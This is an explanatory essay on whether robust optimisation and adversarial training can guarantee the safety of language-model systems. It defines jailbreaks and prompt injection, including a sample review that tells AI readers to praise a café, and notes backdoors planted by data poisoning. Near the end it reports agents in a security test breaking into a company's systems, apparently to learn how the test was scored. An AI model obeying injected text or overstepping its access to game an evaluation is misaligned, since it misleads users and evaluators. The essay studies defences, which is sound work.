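# Whether robust optimisation can guarantee the safety of language-model systems

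## Attacks on inputs, perturbation sets and robust optimisation

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions that must work even when the relevant facts are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of values that the uncertain quantities might take, then picks the option that does best in the worst case. Machine-learning researchers use this method to train models that people may try to fool. The uncertain quantity is then the model's input, and the worst case is the most damaging input an attacker could pick from the set. Most of this work concerned image recognition. Attackers now also write text to get dangerous instructions out of language models or to turn the models against their users, and it is an open question how much of the method's assurance applies to language models.

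### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. For images, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a function that takes a vector x of pixel values and returns a label. The function has adjustable parameters, written θ. To set them, developers gather examples for which they know the correct label y, and use a loss function L(θ, x, y) to measure how far the model's output on x is from y. Ideally they would minimise the expected loss over the distribution of inputs the model will meet, but they do not know that distribution, so they minimise the average loss over the training examples, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) explain in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*. They usually do this by computing the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and repeatedly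 moving θ a small step the opposite way.

A model with a low average loss can still have a very high loss on particular inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, and changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss. The change was too small to see, but it altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to the picture. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the examples they made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

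Attacks on text predate the requirement that changes to the input be tiny. Serban and colleagues date the first publication in the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got e-mails past spam filters by changing the body of the message. Work of that period did not prioritise small changes and could alter every character. The requirement came with later work on neural networks, most of it on images. It is a convention of that research, and attackers need not follow it.

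### Language models and the vocabulary of attacks

A language model has to turn text into numbers before it can process it. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary; "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and uses these lists to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

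A language model is roughly a classifier that runs repeatedly, with the vocabulary as its classes. But while a pixel can become one per cent brighter, a token can only stay the same or be replaced by another. There are points between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", but they correspond to no text that anyone could type. Mistakes are also harder to define for a chat model than for an image classifier, whose output can be checked against the photograph's label. The chat model's developer needs a safety property, a condition that the system's outputs or actions must satisfy, such as never giving instructions for a weapon, and people can disagree about whether a given answer satisfies it.

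Any claim about robustness depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For example, the owner of a recipe chatbot may want it to discuss only food. In one threat model, the attacker is a customer who can type anything but sees only the replies. In another, the attacker is an engineer who has a copy of the parameters and can compute gradients. A defence might stop the customer but not the engineer.

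A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might reword his question until a homework tutor gives him the finished answer it is supposed to withhold. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats jailbreaking as the language-model counterpart of the image attacks. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. For example, if a user asks for a summary of restaurant reviews and one review contains an instruction for AI readers to praise a certain café, the assistant may praise it and mislead the user.

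In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. If a mail filter blocks the word "lottery", a sender who knows this will spell it with a zero. Testing the filter on last year's messages would not reveal this weakness.

The usual score is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours the attacker elicits at least once. These can differ widely. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts at each of ten forbidden behaviours and succeeds once with each has a success rate of 1% by the first measure and 100% by the second. JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 target behaviours that Robey presents in his thesis, uses another language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Judges produce both false positives and false negatives, so Robey compared six of them with the majority verdict of three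 human experts on 100 prompts and responses.

### Uncertainty sets in operations research

Engineers and planners had long before met a milder form of the problem, in which no adversary chose the errors. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) describes a test on 90 planning problems from a standard collection, most of them from real applications. The experimenters solved each problem as if its data were exact, then changed the uncertain figures at random by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution then violated some constraints by more than 50%. Optimal solutions tend to lie at the limit of what the constraints allow, so a small error in the data can make them violate a constraint.

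*Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973) replaced exact figures with sets of possible values. According to Nemirovski, the field ignored the idea for over two decades, until a revival around 1997. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) then gave it a general form, and Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors developed a similar approach in parallel. The planner knows only that the data belong to an uncertainty set U. A solution is feasible only if it meets the constraints for every member of U, and the best solution is the one with the best guaranteed value.

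Their example is a cantilever arm made of thin bars. They first designed it to be as stiff as possible under one expected load. A force a tenth as large, applied elsewhere, produced a compliance (a measure of how far the structure gives way) more than 3,000 times that under the expected load. For the second design, they used an uncertainty set containing the expected load and all loads up to a tenth of its size, and minimised the compliance under the worst load in the set. The new arm was almost as stiff under the expected load, with a compliance of 1.0024 against 1 for the original, and its compliance was at most 1.003 under any of the smaller loads.

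Robustness can reduce expected performance. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) work through an investor's problem in which the uncertainty set contains the returns he wants protection against. A larger set generally lowers both his chance of a loss and his expected return. The set contains what the planner has decided to guard against, without assigning probabilities. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, say explicitly that the user has to specify it.

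One of the basic assumptions in *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) is that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences of a decision if and only if the actual data fall within the set he specified. The method's guarantee therefore does not cover data outside that set. This limit seems reasonable for a bridge, because nobody steers the wind towards a load just outside the engineer's set. But an attacker who knows where the set ends can choose an input outside it.

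### The objective, symbol by symbol

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, carried uncertainty sets into the training of neural networks. Others had already been mixing adversarial examples into training data, and Shaham and colleagues showed that this practice amounts to a form of robust optimisation. They also gave the reason why there has to be a set at all: no solution can behave well if the data may change arbitrarily. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their whole account of attack and defence on the same objective:

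> min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside. L(θ, x′, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the input x′, measured against the answer y. The input x′ is an altered version of an original x, and y is the correct answer for the original. S(x) is the perturbation set, the machine-learning name for the uncertainty set, and contains every altered version of x that the threat model allows. "Max over x′ in S(x)" is the highest loss that any of these versions produces. Finding it is the inner maximisation, the attacker's half of the problem. E is the expected value, here the average over pairs of x and y drawn from the inputs the model will receive. "Min over θ" is the developer's half, the choice of parameters that makes this average as small as possible.

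Robust optimisation chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss when each input x is replaced by the version in S(x), the set of permitted versions of x, that gives the highest loss. Ordinary training is the special case in which S(x) contains only x.

In robust optimisation, the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses an input after the developer has fixed the model's parameters. A stored collection of old attacks does not fit this description, because each attack was the worst input for some earlier model. Adversarial training, in the broad sense, is any training on attacks. It carries out robust optimisation only if the developer keeps finding attacks against the current model throughout training.

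### One training step

To train on a photograph x labelled "cat", the developer first holds θ fixed and picks a random starting point in S(x). The developer then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that makes "cat" less likely, and returns any pixel that has left its permitted range to the edge of that range. Repeating these steps several times is called projected gradient descent, and it produces x′, the worst version the search could find. The developer then computes the gradient of L(θ, x′, "cat") with respect to θ and moves θ one step in the direction that reduces this loss, so that the model does a little better on the altered photograph. In practice, the developer does this for a batch of examples at a time and starts a new search for the next batch with the updated θ.

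Shaham and colleagues used a single search step and expected training to take about twice as long as usual, since each example needs one pass through the network for the search and another for the update. Mądry and colleagues used 7 search steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 40 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. By the same count, 7 steps require 8 passes per example, compared with one in ordinary training.

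This update seems suspicious because it treats x′ as an ordinary training example, although x′ depends on θ. The justification is Danskin's theorem: for a smooth loss, the gradient at the true worst input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly, because their networks' functions have kinks, and that their search finds only an approximate maximum. They rely instead on experiments in which the loss on newly found attacks fell steadily during training.

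Shaham and colleagues note that finding the exact worst input is intractable in general, so an approximate search may find no input that changes the model's decision even when S(x) contains one. Ruling out such an input requires a certificate, which is either a proof that no input in a stated set changes the decision or a bound on the probability that one does.

### Why a limit on each pixel suited images

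Mądry and colleagues chose the pixel-bound set for S(x). It contains every image that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel, so all the pixels may change at once and in different directions. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they set ε to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

The objective scores each perturbed input x′ against the label of the original input x, so every perturbation in S(x) must leave the true class unchanged. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, call this the most important requirement on an uncertainty set. If x were not a picture of a dog but S(x) contained one, training would penalise the model for classifying that picture correctly.

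The pixel-bound set meets this condition very well when ε is small, because a picture of a cat still plainly shows a cat after every pixel has shifted by 3%. It fails completely when ε is large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly. The set is also convenient to compute with, because checking whether an image belongs to it takes one comparison per pixel and the search can move through it in arbitrarily small steps.

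Limiting each pixel's change to ε only partly captures what "looks the same to a person". Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by two pixels, but the shift changes many pixels by far more than ε. Mądry and colleagues named better notions of visual similarity as a direction for future research, and Matyasko and Chau object that one fixed ε treats all images alike when some lie much closer than others to the point where the model's decision changes. Still, researchers could define this perturbation set precisely and attack models within it, and models trained on it became measurably harder to fool within it. Text has no equally obvious perturbation set.

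The developer of a language model cannot restrict inputs to the perturbation set S(x). A user can type any string the interface accepts, and the author of a web page that the model reads can put any text on it. Training on the worst input in S(x) therefore does not by itself guarantee safety against attacks from outside the set.

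## What the guarantee says and where it stops

A developer can solve the min-max problem and still have only a weak guarantee, even for inputs inside the perturbation set S(x).

### What a small worst-case loss proves

If the highest loss over S(x) is small, the loss is small for every input in S(x), so, as Mądry and colleagues put it, no allowed attack will fool the network. How small it has to be depends on the loss function. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A classifier that picks the most probable class can be wrong only if the correct class has a probability of one half or less, and the loss is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the highest loss over S(x) is below ln 2, the model classifies every input in S(x) correctly.

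The objective averages this worst-case loss over many inputs, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the average is 0.01. Every x whose set contains a successful attack has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so such inputs can make up at most 0.01/0.69 of the total, or about 1.4%. The average does not show which inputs these are, and an attacker who can choose the original x as well as its alteration can search for them. The guarantee also depends on the average being low, which solving the optimisation problem does not ensure. If the best parameters available still give an average worst-case loss of 2, the model is easy to fool even when the developer has found those parameters.

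*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines the target, robust risk, without a loss function. Robust risk is the probability that the model makes a mistake on a randomly drawn input x or on any member of x's perturbation set. The thesis requires only that this set not be empty, so the mathematics applies equally to a set that contains every realistic attack and to one that contains none.

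### A linear classifier, worked through

Suppose a spam filter describes each message by three numbers, measured relative to the average message, so they can be negative. It multiplies them by the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), adds up the products and blocks the message if the total is positive. The message x = (1, 0.5, 1) scores 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, so the filter blocks it. The sender wants to push the score below zero.

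Suppose S(x) allows each number to change by up to ε. The sender does best to lower the first number, raise the second and lower the third, each by the full ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. With ε = 0.3, the score cannot fall below 2.0 − 1.05 = 0.95. This calculation is a complete proof that the filter blocks every message in the set. With ε = 0.6, the worst message scores 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1 and gets through. The decision first becomes vulnerable at ε = 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57.

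*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives the general version of this calculation. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that alters the decision is the margin divided by a measure of the size of the weights, here the sum of their absolute values. A neural network has no fixed weights on its inputs, so the paper instead uses the steepest slope found anywhere in a region around x. The decision cannot change within the resulting distance, though the true distance to the nearest change may be much larger.

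If the sender lowers only the first number, by 1.2 from 1 to −0.2, the score drops to −0.4 and the message gets through. The altered message lies outside the ε = 0.3 set, so the proof is still correct even though the filter has failed.

### The search gap

In the linear case, the developer can find the worst input from the signs of the weights, but for a neural network the developer can only search for it approximately. The search gap is the difference between the highest loss the inner maximisation finds and the highest loss over S(x).

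Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this gap by running their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and compared this to cryptography, where security proofs assume an attacker with limited computing time. They conceded that isolated inputs with a much higher loss might exist. Their evidence therefore concerns what an attacker relying only on gradients is likely to find.

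Even a perfect search for the input with the highest loss can miss a successful attack, because the model may still classify that input correctly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example, shown here with ten classes. For one altered image, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less, so its answer is right despite a loss of 2.21. For another, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. The search picks the first image and misses the second, which is the successful attack.

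They propose searching separately for each wrong class, maximising the amount by which its score exceeds that of the correct class. If the true maximum is not positive for any wrong class, no attack in S(x) can succeed. This corrects the objective, but the search for the maximum is still approximate. Their objection does not affect the original guarantee where it applies. If the true worst-case loss is below 0.69, the model makes no mistake anywhere in the set. The problem arises when the developer cannot push the loss that low and trains on whatever the search returns.

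### Bounds from above and below

Worst-case robustness is the share of test inputs x for which no member of S(x) fools the model. It is usually infeasible to compute, but attacks give an upper bound and certificates give a lower bound. If attacks succeed on 40 of 100 inputs, robustness is at most 60%. If certificates cover 25 of the other 60, robustness is at least 25%, and the status of the remaining 35 is unknown. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one.

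An attack that fails does neither. In the spam example with ε = 0.6, only about one in 10,000 of the messages in the set gets past the filter. A tester who tries 1,000 of them at random will find no failure about nine times in ten, although a sender who knows the weights can write a successful message at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot do. They still want defenders to try as hard as possible to break their own systems, since repeated failure by capable and informed attackers is a reason for some confidence, though not a proof.

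Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the quality of the attack used to test it. On one language model with one defence, their attack succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests, averaged over three runs. A mismatch between the text the attack was optimising and the text the model received cut this to 9.3%, which would have made the defence look strong. A larger search budget raised the success rate to 99.3%.

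The full attack reduced the measured robustness of defences without randomness to between 0% and 2%. Against defences that randomly alter the input before the model reads it, the attack still failed on more than 60% of requests. Chen and colleagues do not believe that figure, because the attack could add enough text to change the meaning of a request, and they suspect that the randomness obstructed the search. The certificates they computed for these randomised defences covered only a few changed tokens on average. The true robustness of these defences lies somewhere between what the certificates guarantee and what the attack measured, which is a wide range.

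### The generalisation gap

Training minimises the worst-case loss on the developer's examples, while the objective refers to inputs the model has yet to receive. The generalisation gap is the difference in worst-case loss between the two. It is often modest in ordinary image classification, but Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that it can be very large under attack. Their network correctly classified every CIFAR-10 training image under attack, but only 47% of new images under the same attack. Without an attack, it correctly classified about 87% of new images.

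They also proved that too little data can be part of the problem. They considered two classes of points, each scattered in a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. With suitable settings, a single example is enough to learn a classifier that errs on at most 1% of new points. To make the classifier robust against small changes in every coordinate, the number of examples has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. This holds for every learning method, so a better search would not remove the requirement. Real photographs are not distributed in bell-shaped clouds. On MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white, they found only a small gap.

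According to the summary of research in *Does Order Matter* (2026), continued adversarial training can keep improving the worst-case loss on the training data while performance on new data under attack deteriorates. Robey and colleagues attribute this deterioration to the wrong target in the inner search, and their corrected method avoided it. But the method's final robustness was comparable to that of standard adversarial training, so the correction does not seem to have removed the need for more data.

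The inputs that a language model's training failed to cover can be very ordinary. A model may refuse a request that comes with an elaborately optimised attack, then comply when the user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a failure of generalisation. The past-tense request is a natural input with its own perturbation set, but no training example was close to it.

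The method trains on prompts from a text generator that imitates the real distribution of prompts leading to harmful answers. The resulting error in the worst-case risk is provably at most 2M times the generator's average distance from the real distribution, where M is the largest possible loss. Nobody knows how to measure that distance directly for natural language. Even the worst-case risk is an average over the distribution, and a user trying to cause harm does not pick prompts at random.

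### The set gap

The sender who changed one number by 1.2 exploited the set gap, which is the difference between the inputs in S(x) and the inputs an attacker can submit. This gap would remain even with a perfect search and unlimited training data.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Under attacks within that limit, it classified 90.3% of the digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.6% when the attacks were instead limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows larger changes to a few pixels, and to 4.2% when they were limited by the sum of all the pixel changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had already pointed out that attacks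 under this last kind of limit could break the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood several months of public scrutiny.

Maini and colleagues enlarged the set by training on the union of all three, and the share of digits that survived every attack rose from 3.7% to 58.4%. But accuracy against the original per-pixel attacks fell from 90.3% to 62.7%, and the larger set still leaves out some inputs, such as rotated digits, except where a rotation happens to fall within one of the three limits. Some attacks do not alter the model's input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts attacks on a finished model with poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and notes that adversarial training may harden a classifier without detecting a backdoor planted this way.

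A developer could try to learn the right perturbation set instead of specifying it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies this approach and finds that the achievable guarantee depends on what kind of access the learner has to the unknown set. In one version, the learner practises against an imperfect attacker, and the resulting model may be easy for a different attacker to defeat. Information about what real attackers can do still has to come from outside the method.

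### The specification gap

When an image classifier is shown a photograph of a cat, a cross-entropy training loss below 0.69 means that it answers "cat", which is what the developer wants. With a language model, the developer wants the outputs to satisfy a safety property, and the training loss is only a proxy for that property. The specification gap is the difference between achieving a low loss and satisfying the safety property.

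The training method of Hu and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Its loss compares the probability of one particular harmful answer with that of one particular refusal, and training lowers the first and raises the second. The loss does not cover the many other ways to write the same harmful answer. If that refusal had almost all of the probability, the probability of all the other versions would be bounded too, but the model would then have to refuse every such request in the same words. In practice, developers rely on the model to generalise over outputs as well, from one answer to others like it.

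*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that ideas of harm vary with culture and context, and that some benchmarks count verbatim copying of protected text as a security failure even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. Such a score mixes up how well a model withstands attack with what its developer wanted it to do. Most tests also use another language model to judge the output, and the paper cites evidence that these judges were often only slightly better than chance. A robust-optimisation proof could at most show that the judge's verdict stays the same across S(x).

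### From the gaps to an argument

Three of the gaps concern how well a developer carries out the method or chooses its loss, and better work could narrow them. The set gap supports a more general argument:

1. Robust optimisation constrains the model's behaviour only on S.
2. Real attackers can use inputs outside S.
3. Nothing in the method bounds the model's behaviour outside S.
4. So robust optimisation does not guarantee safety.

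Premise 1 follows from the formula, which contains only the loss on members of S(x). Training also changes the model's behaviour on inputs outside S(x), since the same parameters process every input, but the objective does not measure those changes.

A developer could try to close the set gap by putting every possible text into S. This can't work for image classifiers, because some alterations destroy the thing the classifier is supposed to recognise. It makes sense in principle for a language model because, as Hu and colleagues observe, the output must be harmless whatever the prompt, so no alteration can make the right answer wrong. A model that refused everything would meet this requirement. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just twenty tokens, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so the search gap would be immense.

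Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and for most systems it seems clearly true. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the situations that researchers had cited as reasons to defend against tiny changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they reported finding none in which an attacker would need to keep the change imperceptible. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

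A machine whose only inputs are five buttons is an exception. Its designer can list every input, so S contains everything an attacker can submit. Premise 2 is then false, and the guarantee would cover the machine fully. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack from outside the declared set does not refute a defence that only claimed to work inside it. It may show that the defence is of limited use. They also defend research on small sets, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

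Premise 3 is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because a model that has learned to ignore one kind of manipulation may have learned something about the task that helps against others. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against per-pixel changes. It was right 50.7% of the time under such attacks and 57.3% of the time under attacks limited by straight-line distance, which it had not seen in training. Hu and colleagues likewise report that their language models resisted several kinds of attack not used in training.

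But the same CIFAR-10 network was right only 16.0% of the time when the limit applied to the sum of the changes, and the digit classifier did badly on both of the unfamiliar sets. Researchers could not have predicted these differences from the training objective and found them only by running the attacks. Protection beyond S has therefore been shown only for the attacks that researchers have tried, and only to the extent that they tried them well. Protection that usually works is valuable against accidental failures, but much less so against an attacker, who needs to find only one exception.

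A proof can sometimes cover more than the declared set. In the spam example, the filter had a margin of 0.95 at ε = 0.3, and the same calculation shows that it is safe up to ε = 0.57. But this only proves the claim for a larger set, and the message with one number changed by 1.2 is outside that set and still gets through. Premise 3 therefore holds in the form the argument needs, and the conclusion follows if "guarantee" means a proof that covers what attackers can do. This does not show that adversarial training is useless, and a developer may have good reason to prefer a model trained that way.

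### Harm without an attacker

Robustness means that behaviour stays acceptable when someone alters the input, whereas safety means that the system does not cause harm on any input, altered or not. A chatbot that gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks is unsafe, even though rewording the request does not change its behaviour. Similarly, Schmidt and colleagues mention that a two-class classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust on one class and always wrong on the other.

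Gilmer and colleagues describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged and hopes the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each defended model made some errors on ordinary test data. Many of the defences also raised that error rate, which made the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones. Whether such a defence is worth using depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

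Worst-case search can also uncover ordinary failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it quickly. This helps with accidents inside S, but not when the model pursues a task by harmful means that its training never penalised. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

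## What the image-classifier results established

Researchers have tested robust optimisation more thoroughly on image classifiers than on any other kind of model. Adversarial training was the strongest practical defence in those tests, but the best networks trained this way still misclassify about a quarter of small photographs under attack, even when the attacker stays inside the perturbation set.

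### Projected gradient descent on digits and photographs

Mądry and colleagues carried out the inner maximisation by repeating one update:

> x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the altered image after t steps and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction at each pixel, up or down, so every pixel moves by the same step size α. The projection Π moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

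For the CIFAR-10 photographs, α was 2 brightness levels and ε was 8, so a pixel with an original value of 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, then 107. The next step would take it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14 levels, nearly the full width of its range, so the search can reach almost any point in the set from its random start.

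For the MNIST digits, ε was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search took 40 steps of 0.01. A small network trained in the ordinary way classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% correctly without an attack (its clean accuracy) and 93.2% when attacked with the same 40-step search (its robust accuracy). Robust accuracy fell to 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points and kept the most damaging result.

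The photographs were much harder. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, whereas the same architecture could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against the 7-step search used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step search. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

They also found that robust classification needs a larger network. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images from one another, but a robust one has to separate the whole boxes of permitted images around them, which takes a more complicated boundary. Their smallest digit networks could learn ordinary classification but gave the same answer for every digit when trained against projected gradient descent.

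### Stored attacks and weak searches

Running a new search for every training example takes a lot of computation. A developer could instead attack one model, store the results and train later models on them. The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that this gives poor protection, because a model can do very well on attacks computed against another model and still be easy to fool with attacks computed against itself. Mądry and colleagues ran the same 7-step search against three different networks and showed the resulting images to their robust network. It classified 86.0% correctly when the attacks had targeted a network with ordinary training, almost as many as without an attack. The figure was 64.2% when they had targeted an independently trained robust copy, and 50.0% when they had targeted the network itself.

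In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a defence that relied partly on stored attacks. Its developers trained one model, generated attacks on it with a multi-step search, and added these to the training data of a second model, which also trained on new single-step attacks. At an ε of 0.015, about half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the second model had a robust accuracy of 16%, while the method of Mądry and colleagues achieved over 70%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the stored attacks, because the new attacks were weak too.

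A single-step search is weak because it relies on the loss rising in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the set. Mądry and colleagues found that this approximation works tolerably well when ε is small. When ε is large, the search produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network learns to recognise them but has no resistance to the images that the multi-step search finds.

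Researchers kept trying to make single-step training work because it takes much less computation than multi-step training. The remaining difficulty is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attacks it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast method its authors knew collapsed this way in half its runs. Their correction prevented the collapse in all four runs and gave a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method, which took several times as much computation, did better in their comparison.

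The weakness also returns when the set of allowed changes grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a single-step method nearly matched multi-step training on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, at the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. Its robust accuracy was 22.68%, compared with 23.78% for multi-step training. At a limit of 32 levels, robust accuracy was zero for the single-step method and 4.13% for multi-step training.

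### Nine defences under adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who has the model's parameters. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient missing, random or misleading. A gradient search then fails even though the set of allowed inputs still contains some that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that avoided this problem and stayed within the limits each defence's developers had set. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Without adversarial training, the six had robust accuracies between 0% and 9%.

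One of these defences, thermometer encoding, is especially relevant to text because it made the input discrete. It replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, so the brightness could no longer change smoothly. Its developers wrote a search that could handle these codes, ran it during training as the min-max objective requires, and measured a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the developers' search, then reduced it to 30% with a better one, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Running a new search at every training step can still produce a weak model if the search is poor.

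Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept a robust accuracy of 47%. They also found that the original evaluation had checked for all their warning signs of obfuscated gradients. These signs include a multi-step attack doing no better than a single-step one, and an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Either one means the attack's search has probably got stuck.

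Projected-gradient training therefore held up against later attacks because its developers had trained and tested it with a search that later attackers could not improve much. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the 47% accuracy under attack was real. The attacker still succeeded on more than half of the photographs.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. If a stronger attack is known to reduce a model's accuracy further, it lists the lower figure. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published two months later, still ranked that model first. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench model had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

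The second-place model shows why the extra column for stronger attacks matters. It is the leading model with an added component called MeanSparse, which reduces small variations in the network's internal values. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack using a 2018 technique from Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the model without MeanSparse.

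Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97%, higher than any in the leaderboard's top rows, and a clean accuracy of 95.76% in a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of the convolutional networks that had held the record. They measured the robust accuracy themselves with AutoAttack, and the MeanSparse case is a reason to wait for adaptive attacks before relying on a lead of about one point.

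Making an image classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust CIFAR-10 models all had a clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 points below that of undefended models with the same architecture.

The leading model on RobustBench comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial photographs, and fitted a formula to the results:

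> L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The loss here combines performance with and without an attack. A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the experiments, and B and E are larger when the artificial images are less realistic. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. With perfectly realistic training images, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

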